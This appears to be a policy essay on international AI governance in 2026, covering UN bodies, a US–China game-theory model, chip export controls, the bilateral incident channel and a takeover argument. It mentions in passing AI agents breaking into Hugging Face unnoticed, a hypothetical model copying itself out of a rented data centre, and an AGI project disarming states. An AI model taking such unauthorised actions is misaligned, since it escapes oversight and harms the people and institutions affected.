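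People also have unequal stakes in many international rules. A country that depends on exports has more at stake in a trade agreement than one that hardly trades. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, examines the philosopher Thomas Christiano's defence of voluntary agreements among democratic states. On Christiano's view, law made by equal votes would be illegitimate where stakes are unequal. Lefkowitz thinks voluntary agreements handle unequal stakes better than a world democracy would because each state can decide whether to join.

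A Tuvaluan has as much to lose from human extinction as a Californian, but the cost of a six-month pause in AI development would fall mainly on American and Chinese companies and their investors. This suggests dividing the decision. Everyone has a claim to an equal say in how much risk of disaster is tolerable, while the governments that host the developers have a better claim to choose how to stay below that limit. Only the second decision has to be made in days, so a worldwide vote on the limit need not delay it.

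### What governments built in 2026

Governments tried several of these designs in 2026.

| Body or event | Members | Mandate | Powers | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts from all five UN regions | To assess the evidence, for three years | Publishes reports | A first report in July and a brief on loss of control in September |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members, with companies, researchers and campaigners attending | To discuss AI governance | None over its members | One session, with a second due in May 2027 |
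| World AI Cooperation Organization | China and 28 other states | To cooperate on AI development and governance | Chinese officials call it a platform for cooperation | A founding agreement |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 leaders at its launch | To promote testing, incident reports and a possible new institution | None | Support from the UN Secretary-General |
| Security Council briefing | 15 states, addressed by three chief executives | To discuss AI's risks | The Council can bind every state | Speeches, but no reported order |

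The two UN bodies have the best claim to giving everyone a fair say. The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July after six months of consultations that drew over 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner and colleagues. It was the first international AI forum to include all 193 governments alongside companies and civil society. At a private discussion two weeks later, some specialists called it the first real chance for governments in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) to shape AI governance. Others found the talks abstract. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, ten months after the first, so governments could not use the Dialogue to respond to an urgent warning.

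In the submissions, governments were the only group to put building up countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A universal body that followed its members' wishes might therefore spend most of its time on access to AI rather than on catastrophic risk. Natorski finds that states still make the decisive choices in such meetings, even when companies and campaigners attend.

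The scientific panel has been quicker. On 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, the panel published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, which warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, had declined to recommend policies in its first report because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. This probably makes the panel easier for rival governments to trust, but it means someone else has to decide what to do.

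Someone in Geneva asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power rather than "a performative seat at the table". In Stokel-Walker's account, she replied that agreement among 193 states was almost impossible and that governments could never build the UN today. A deputy head of the ITU added that binding global rules on AI were essentially unachievable in the present political climate.

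China took a different route when its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement there. A year is quick for a new international organisation, and a single powerful sponsor and a mandate that few developing countries would dislike must have helped. Görgen, who works for Brazil's development ministry, sees it as an attempt to approach AI governance from the standpoint of the Global South. But the founders left out the United States, and India has stayed away because it and Beijing distrust each other, according to The Tribune. The organisation cannot stop a dangerous American model, and its members depend heavily on China's willingness to let it act against a Chinese one.

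### The Call for Control

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the UN. The signatories want mandatory testing of frontier models before release, independent evaluators with sufficient access, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

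Press reports differ on the number of signatories. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which contains the text and names, had 22 signatories at its launch. They came from 20 countries plus the European Commission, because two were Finnish and one was Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president. The Finnish-language announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, gives 22 countries. Other leaders can still sign, so the list may have grown.

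The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, a broader mix than the G7. They have about 500 million people, or 6% of the world's population. If von der Leyen's signature counts for the whole European Union, that rises to about 9%. The United States and China together have about 21%, so a two-power forum would represent more than twice as many people as the Call's supporters, if governments represent everyone they rule. The Call has a better claim mainly because many more governments, most of them democratic, chose to support it, and because anyone can read its terms.

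The call is still only a statement that creates no agency, sets no thresholds and binds nobody, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). None of the five governments with a veto in the Security Council signed at the launch. The General Assembly could set up a body without them but could not give it power over them. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that António Guterres welcomed the initiative on the day of the launch and urged UN members to explore the proposed institution.

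Some critics think the leaders should rely on the authority governments already have. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Aguirre similarly asks every country to license AI systems and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market.

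Their alternative has an advantage in legitimacy. A parliament that bans an unsafe product at home is using authority its voters have already given it, and it doesn't need other countries' consent. But most countries' bans would only keep the product out of their own markets. A Kenyan ban could not stop a training run in Texas, and a model that escaped from that run could still reach Kenyan computers.

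### The companies at the Security Council

On 23 September the Security Council heard from Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clem Delangue of Hugging Face. Altman asked for international standards, quick and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei said the risks were bigger than any one company.

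These admissions are useful because they show what a forum has to improve on. Nobody in Kenya or India voted for the executives who now decide when to release frontier AI. A small forum would exclude most of the world, as its critics say, but it would exclude less of it than the present arrangement does.

The executives' promises also show why institutional integrity matters. Both companies said they would slow down if they recognised a threat, but ABC News noted that both had released new models in the week or so since first calling for restraint. The releases did not necessarily break the promises, because each company decides for itself what counts as a threat. An outside body with published thresholds could check such promises. ABC News reported no order from the Council, and the day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected global regulation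 of AI.

### The complaint against a duopoly

Two days after the briefing, Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue and an incident channel of their own. An opinion article in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, complained that the two had built "a private room for themselves". It argued that middle powers were asking for an open system while the great powers were offering "a duopoly's switchboard". The article accepted that the channel might prevent a misunderstanding between the two governments, but warned that talks that begin with strategic stability could end with the two setting rules for everybody else.

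Görgen had raised a related complaint in July, aimed mainly at the United States and its companies. He argues that the profits from AI go to a few firms from two countries, while the job losses will spread worldwide and fall hardest on economies that export the services AI agents are learning to perform. He expects institutions created only by Washington and its allies to manage the change for their members and "leave everyone else managing the consequences". He also objects that the heads of the leading American AI companies have been designing the bodies that would regulate them.

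The complaint is weak against a channel that only passes warnings. If two governments telephone each other about an escaped model, India loses nothing, and it benefits if the call prevents a crisis. The complaint is much stronger once the two governments define an "incident" or a "capability threshold", because other countries may then have to build their laws around those definitions. For example, a threshold set just above the best American and Chinese models would allow those models but stop India from later building a more capable one.

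India has objected to a similar arrangement before. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised five states as nuclear powers because they had tested a bomb before 1967, and required every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. India refused to join. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998, when the politician Jaswant Singh called the treaty's division of the world "nuclear apartheid". The treaty may have succeeded overall, since far fewer states have nuclear weapons than many people in the 1960s feared. But it never bound India, one of the countries most able to ignore it. An AI agreement could tolerate fewer such exceptions if everyone's safety depended on the least careful country.

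The Indian government's own position on AI is less definite. It did not sign the Call at its launch, and neither did Japan, South Korea or Britain. The Tribune article recommends using the rivalry between Washington and Beijing as leverage, because each wants customers and allies in countries like India and the two can't easily collude against them. It urges Delhi to influence the definitions now, before the two powers settle them and present them as fact. This is sensible, but countries with smaller markets have less leverage.

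### What the remedies cost in speed

The forum's founders could answer much of the complaint without giving 193 governments a vote in an emergency. Six changes would help, and most of them would delay setting up the forum more than they would slow its response to an alarm.

Open accession would let any state join if it met published conditions, such as having an official on duty at all hours and the legal power to act on a warning. Staff could vet applicants in quiet periods, so vetting need not delay an urgent decision. But a larger membership would make secrets harder to keep. A warning about an unfixed software flaw is more dangerous to send to sixty governments than to nine, and officials might hold it back for a day or two while they decided who should see it.

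Reserving seats for regions without a frontier developer would barely slow a forum that decides by supermajority, but would make it harder for one that needs consensus to act quickly. Suppose each government independently has a 90% chance of answering and voting yes within twelve hours. With nine members, the chance of getting six yes votes is about 99%. Adding three reserved seats and requiring eight votes out of twelve keeps it above 99%. If everyone had to agree, adding the seats would lower the chance from 39% to 28%. The estimate also assumes that the new members would be as willing to act as the old ones, which could be wrong if they valued access to AI more than caution.

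Reporting to the UN would not delay an emergency response if the report came afterwards, perhaps within 30 days. Requiring the Security Council's approval beforehand would be a serious mistake. The Council took 17 days to adopt Resolution 1373, even though all five permanent members agreed on it. Prior approval would also let Britain, France or Russia veto an action that the United States and China had already agreed on.

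Shared testing capacity would let other countries check the forum's claims. The Call's signatories want every region to have access to trusted evaluation, and in July a Chinese state-backed academy launched an initiative to pool testing tools and expertise worldwide. Stokel-Walker points out that whoever writes the tests decides what counts as safe, so it matters that more than two countries can write them. Having a second laboratory repeat each test before the forum acted might delay a decision by a week. Repeating the test afterwards would avoid that delay, and a good record might make the forum's next warning more convincing.

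Benefit sharing would give countries that accept limits something in return, such as computing time for their researchers or cheap access to medical models. The consultations before the Global Dialogue suggest that many governments care about this more than about votes on safety. But negotiating who gets what could delay the forum's founding by months or years. The forum could start first and settle the benefits later, though outsiders would have reason to doubt a promise with no date. The nuclear powers promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue disarmament, and more than half a century later they still have thousands of warheads.

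A sunset clause makes the forum expire unless its members renew it. Tanner and colleagues note that the UN panel already has a three-year limit. Such a clause probably speeds up the founding, because governments commit to less, and it gives excluded states a fixed date on which to press for better terms. But if renewal talks ran six months late after every three-year term, the forum would be unable to operate about 14% of the time. Letting the emergency rules continue during the talks would avoid this gap, but the extension would need its own deadline, or members who liked the old terms could stall indefinitely.

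All six changes assume that the two leading powers want to act and that others want to take part. Outsiders may have more to fear from a forum that never meets because Washington and Beijing both prefer to keep racing. The Call's idea of convening states when AI reaches a capability threshold addresses this directly. If the holders of reserved seats could also demand a meeting within twelve hours, the two powers could still vote against a pause, but they would have to do so in front of the others. The drawback is that nine or twelve governments would occasionally lose a night to an unnecessary meeting.

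## How do competition and export controls change the balance?

Washington and Beijing would vote for a pause only if each preferred holding back to racing ahead. That depends on how dangerous each thinks AI is, and on how much each would lose if it held back while the other did not. American export controls on AI chips affect how much each would lose, and have also become one of the main subjects of dispute between the two governments.

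### A game with two powers

Suppose that two powers must each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race towards more capable AI or hold back. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead. If either races, there is a chance, *p*, of a catastrophe in which each power loses 100. The table gives the expected result for one power.

| What happens | If *p* is 5% | If *p* is 20% |
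|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 5 | −10 |
| Its rival races alone | −15 | −30 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |

With *p* at 5%, each power does better by racing whatever its rival does. Racing brings 5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −5 instead of −15 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get −5 each, although both would get 0 if they held back. With *p* at 20%, a power that is sure its rival will hold back should do the same, because racing alone would bring −10 instead of 0. If it expects its rival to race, it will still race, because racing brings −20 and holding back brings −30. Game theorists call the 5% case a prisoner's dilemma and the 20% case an assurance game.

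In a prisoner's dilemma, promises to hold back need enforcement, because either power would gain 5 by breaking its promise. If punishment were certain, a penalty of more than 5 would keep a power to its promise as long as its rival also held back. A penalty of more than 10 would make holding back the better choice even if its rival raced. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, the penalties would have to be twice as large.

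In an assurance game, a forum only has to make each power confident enough that the other will hold back. Holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will do the same is above 10% divided by *p*, which is 50% when *p* is 20% and 20% when *p* is 50%. Visits to data centres and regular contact between officials might provide that much confidence, even if the forum couldn't punish anyone.

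The game changes only if both governments believe that *p* is above 10%. If Washington puts it at 5% and Beijing at 20%, Washington will race, and Beijing will race because it expects Washington to. Talks about the evidence can therefore matter more than they seem to. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about risk was "the low-hanging fruit" for the two governments. If it persuaded both that *p* was 20%, a much weaker forum would be enough. They probably don't both believe that yet. President Trump has called superintelligence "almost completely good", according to VOA, though he added that it has "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful".

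The game leaves out a lot. It uses arbitrary numbers and assumes that the two powers are equal and that neither can change course after seeing what the other does. It also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although American companies race each other as well as their Chinese rivals.

It also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer instead added an independent 20% chance of catastrophe, two racers would create a 36% chance. A power whose rival was racing would then expect −36 from joining in and −30 from holding back, so it would hold back. At 5% each, it would still race. A single shared risk better describes a dangerous ability that spreads once anyone has built it, while separate risks are closer to accidents inside a laboratory.

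### What chip controls do to each side

Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The best chip that Chinese companies can now buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Many have found ways around the limits. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. If the United States closed both routes and China could not replace what it lost, China would have almost 40% less compute than expected. If its compute had been doubling every year, that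 loss would set it back almost nine months.

A leader with a longer lead loses less by pausing. A four-month pause would cut a six-month lead to two months, but an 18-month lead only to 14. In the game, suppose that export controls reduce the leader's loss when it holds back alone from 10 to 2. With *p* at 20%, the leader would then hold back if it saw more than a 17% chance that its rival would do the same. Without the controls, it would need to see more than a 50% chance.

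The country targeted by the controls may instead become harder to reassure, because it may fear that falling further behind would be permanent. If its loss from holding back alone rises from 10 to 20, it has to be 67% sure that its rival will hold back too. Controls might also halve what it could gain by racing alone, which would lower the figure to 57%, still higher than before the controls. An agreement needs both countries, so making one easier to reassure doesn't help much if the other becomes harder to reassure.

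A lead by itself also doesn't make the leader want to pause. With *p* at 5%, racing alone still brings a gain of 5, even if the leader would lose little by waiting. The leader would have a reason to stop only if being well ahead reduced what it gained from going further. If the gain from racing alone fell from 10 to 3, for example, racing would bring a loss of 2.

Controls also give the leading country something to trade. The US could offer better chips in return for inspections, and the amount of compute that Chinese companies rent abroad suggests they want those chips. But the offer loses value as China builds its own chip industry. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as Chinese companies tried to build their own chips. He thought those companies were "probably many years behind", in which case the leverage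 could last a while. But Chinese companies that pass up a better chip they are allowed to buy seem to value independence more than performance.

Washington has also weakened its offer, because Beijing has little reason to make concessions for chips it may be able to buy later anyway. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested in a television interview that the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

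Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel there that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks, according to VOA. This might be a reason to widen the gap until Beijing stops trying to catch up, but a larger gap could also make Beijing work harder and trust Washington less. A China that made all its own chips would also be beyond the reach of schemes such as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement.

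### A coalition of democracies or a minimum framework

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that democracies should widen their lead in AI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use military superiority to pressure its rivals and offer them a share in AI's benefits, until they found it better to accept its terms than to compete. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he added that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He argued for a coalition of democracies again in June 2026, and Anthropic has made a similar case in its scenarios for 2028.

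A careful country without a lead cannot pause without letting a less careful one take the lead. If the less careful country also uses AI to monitor its own people, a decisive lead might let it monitor people in other countries too. The coalition can start without Beijing's consent because its members make most of what goes into an advanced chip. They could probably also agree on stricter rules than any group that included China could.

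A critique in the *Cairo Review of Global Affairs* opposes this approach, and Liu Chong, a Chinese security researcher, argues for a minimum framework that could survive rivalry. The most obvious problem with the coalition is that nothing obliges the leader to use its lead time for caution. Trump and Bessent both described a lead to be kept rather than used in this way. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

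A coalition could address this by writing the pause into its rules, for example by promising six months of extra testing whenever its lead passed a year, but no government has offered to do so.

A lead over China also does little to reduce competition among American companies. One that waits three months for safety tests may lose its customers to another long before a Chinese company catches up. A coalition would therefore need rules for its own developers as well as limits on its rivals' access to chips.

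A minimum framework requires much less. The two powers could go on competing and distrusting each other, as long as they kept a few emergency contacts and warned each other of accidents. Those contacts are hard to keep open when relations are bad. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several rounds of military talks and suspended talks on climate change. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI accident during a crisis over Taiwan could easily look like an attack, and China might not answer a call about it. Even a reliable hotline would not slow the race, so a minimum framework is enough only if the main danger is misunderstanding.

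### A club of suppliers and a channel between rivals

These two strategies need different forums. A club of suppliers keeps China out and tries to preserve a lead, while a channel between rivals has to include China and works only if both sides are willing to admit to accidents.

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a suppliers' club for AI. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy and chips. Its declaration is not binding. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore, and two Gulf monarchies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, joined a month later. This makes it more a group of useful suppliers and investors than a coalition of democracies.

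The US government does not fully trust some of these partners. In November 2026 it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for some companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that chip designers based in Israel cannot get "authorized" status under the same rule and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

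The Cold War precedent is CoCom, a committee that the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It had no treaty and worked by unanimous agreement, yet it lasted until 1994. But Britain dropped the committee's stricter limits on trade with China in 1957, against American wishes, and in the 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company, Kongsberg, sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. A group of suppliers can therefore last for decades if its members share an adversary, but some of them will still sell restricted technology if the price is high enough.

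The United States and the Soviet Union kept talking despite the CoCom embargo. They opened their hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on nuclear arsenals in 1972. But separate bodies handled the embargo and the talks, and there is a strong reason to keep export controls and talks separate for AI too.

Suppose a Chinese company finds that its model has copied itself out of a rented data centre in Malaysia. To give a useful warning, Beijing would have to tell Washington where the servers were and roughly how many chips the company was using. The Commerce Department could use that information to cut off the company's access to the chips, so Beijing might leave out those details or say nothing until it had moved the work elsewhere. A Soviet leader who used the hotline to explain an accidental missile launch would not have faced this risk, because the United States did not supply Soviet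 missiles.

A partial remedy would be to copy how aviation handles near misses. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected their confidential reports of these incidents. The aviation regulator agreed not to use the reports against them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A channel for AI incidents could be run by staff with no part in export controls, and both governments could promise not to use warnings to enforce those controls. Beijing would have reason to doubt that promise, but it could test it first by reporting a minor incident.

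A single body is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes well, though a government can belong to a separate body for each. Only leaders can link the two purposes, by offering to relax export controls in return for restraint that inspectors have verified.

### From Beijing to Washington

Diplomacy in 2026 tested both strategies at once. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi promised "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". An assessment by Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the new channels for dialogue would deliver.

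On 24 September, two days after Trump's UN speech against global regulation of AI, China's commerce ministry said that China and the US had just held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The two governments had held one earlier meeting on AI risk, in Geneva in May 2024, but announced no second round.

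Xi Jinping was in Washington that same week. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and here it covers AI in general. The fact sheet said that the next exchange would take place by November and that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. They would also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

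The United States rejected global rules on Tuesday and agreed to a bilateral channel by the weekend. The two decisions are consistent because the channel lets it receive warnings without having to obey anyone. Accounts differ slightly on how firmly the two sides committed. The White House wrote that they had "agreed to establish" the channel, whereas HeadTopics, summarising reports from Singapore, describes an agreement in principle to explore one.

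Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, and to warn each other directly of serious incidents. Comparing test methods may be the most useful of these, because it could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together.

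### The chip rule of 16 November

Six days later the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how it works. Anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence if the centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. The rule also covers chips already in place if the centre's owner later starts renting them out in this way.

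The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the chip speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 calculations. The rule therefore allows small projects but restricts frontier training. If training methods became ten times as efficient within two years, though, the same 750 chips could produce an equally capable model in about a year, and the Commerce Department would have to lower the limit to keep the same effect.

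The rule requires exporters to check who owns a foreign data centre's customers and to keep records. Any system for verifying an international agreement would need much the same information. For now it goes to American exporters and officials, who have no duty to share it with a forum.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. It formally cancelled the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced. According to Holland & Knight, this removed a control on exporting model weights, so American policy became stricter on chips and, on paper, looser on models.

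Courts may still review the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had backed a bill that would have given it authority over remote access. The law firm also sees signs of a split inside the government, because the department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

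The Treasury was therefore behind both the dialogue and the chip rule. This is an advantage in principle, because the same officials could offer to ease the rule in return for progress in the dialogue. But Beijing learned that agreeing to talk about safety had earned it no relief on chips.

China's commerce ministry replied on 17 November that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). Trump was in Manila that day with the leaders of India, Australia and Japan, seeking closer cooperation on AI (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation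 over new AI chip restrictions*).

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that both men favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

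The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed on military AI. He said that humans should always take part in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would check it, and that they have yet to settle what counts as a major action.

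Xi and President Biden had already reached a narrower but firmer understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put this in writing. It covered only one decision, so a breach would at least be easy to define. "Involving" a human in a battle is harder to define, since it could mean an officer who weighs the evidence for an hour or one who approves a hundred targets a minute. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

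The meeting went ahead three days after the chip rule came out, and Beijing's first response was mild. On 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was "having some patience" but had "many options". It has since announced export controls on certain robots and their key components and software, starting 29 December, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

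Contact between the two governments thus survived one serious quarrel over chips, which is modest evidence for a minimum framework. But it may have survived for reasons that will not last, and a channel for AI accidents also has to work under Xi's and Trump's successors. The Straits Times notes that Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. Trump told him in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

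### Global reach without a global authority

Events in these months give little reason to expect a world authority over AI. The US government will not accept global rules for American companies, and the Chinese government objects to American rules for Chinese ones. The two presidents had not discussed what "minimal" safeguards meant, and were far from giving an outside body the final say over both of them. This evidence covers less than a year and only one American administration, so it cannot establish what a later one might accept. After the Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but Congress could do both without submitting to a world authority.

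Through its export controls, the United States has begun to exercise a small part of the authority a world government would have. A Malaysian company that wants to rent 1,000 advanced chips to a Chinese customer now needs permission from the US government, although Malaysia had no vote on the rule. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be one dominant state, and control over chips is a more realistic route to that kind of singleton than a constitutional convention. But the current power is still far from a singleton, because it covers one product and will last only while the best chips depend on American technology.

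### What the incident channel contains so far

The communication channel for AI incidents is the only part of a narrow forum that the United States and China have agreed to build together. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report from late September, noted that the channel had no start date and that the governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. The Shenzhen meeting did not visibly settle these details.

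| What a working channel needs | What the two governments have announced |
|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China |
| Subject | Serious AI incidents |
| Start date | None |
| Definition of an incident | None |
| Information to share | Not specified |
| Deadline for a warning | None |
| Staff on duty | None |
| Power to request or order a pause | None |

Some of the missing parts would be fairly easy to supply. Paul Triolo, the consultant who suggested unauthorised access by an AI agent as a trigger, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would distinguish accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. She thought news of any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders. Officials could agree on that rule within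 weeks, because neither side gains if the other misreads such an accident.

Rules for lesser incidents will take longer because they reveal more about each side's companies. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful when tensions rose, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. McGuire suspected that the September results were already close to the most the relationship would allow.

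Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports, citing sources, that the United States had pared back the summit's wider agenda and cast it as a backdrop for that meeting. The two leaders will reportedly discuss AI regulation, trade and Taiwan. The trade truce between their countries expires on 10 January 2027. The two countries held their September talks on AI within the trade consultations, so a breakdown over tariffs could close the AI channel before anyone has used it.

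## Could a narrow body grow into a world government?

The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is more likely to lapse than to take on new powers, but other proposed AI bodies would start with much more power. If one of them could become a world government without anyone intending it, founding a narrow body would not avoid the risk of permanent tyranny. The change could happen quickly, if the body controlled an AI system that could overwhelm everyone else, or slowly, if governments kept giving it more tasks.

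### A government that nobody founded

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the quick route. Forethought is a research group that studies how the world might manage very advanced AI. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), it means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, posted the same argument on a discussion forum with fuller notes. It runs as follows:

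1. A company, a government or a group of governments builds AGI first and can make it follow instructions.
2. Someone has to decide whose instructions it follows. The most obvious choice is the project's own board, which would also have the last word on changing the AI's rules.
3. The AI improves so fast that it soon becomes superintelligent. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.
4. The project now has overwhelming power. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.
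5. Unless others intervene in time, the board decides what happens to the world. It might hand power back, but nobody could make it do so.

No one votes to create a world government at any point. MacAskill and Hadshar think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but they also list milder possibilities, including one in which progress hits bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice while it was happening. This casts some doubt on the assumption that the builders could control the AI they had built. A board that could not control its AGI could not use it to govern the world, though losing control of it might be worse than being ruled by the board.

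The third and fourth steps also require the jump in ability to be fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. Progress in 2026 was fast but not very concentrated. The length of task that models could complete doubled about every four months, but open models trailed the frontier by only about four months. Suppose a leader reaches AGI four months before its nearest rival. If research continues at the same pace, the leader's systems will handle tasks twice as long as the rival's when the rival reaches AGI. If AGI makes research three times as fast, the leader will make a year's progress in those four months, and its systems will handle tasks eight times as long. If research becomes ten times as fast, they will handle tasks about 1,000 times as long. Task length is only a rough guide to power, but these figures suggest that the same short lead could be harmless or decisive depending on how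 much AGI speeds up research. Nobody knows yet how large that speedup would be or how long it could last.

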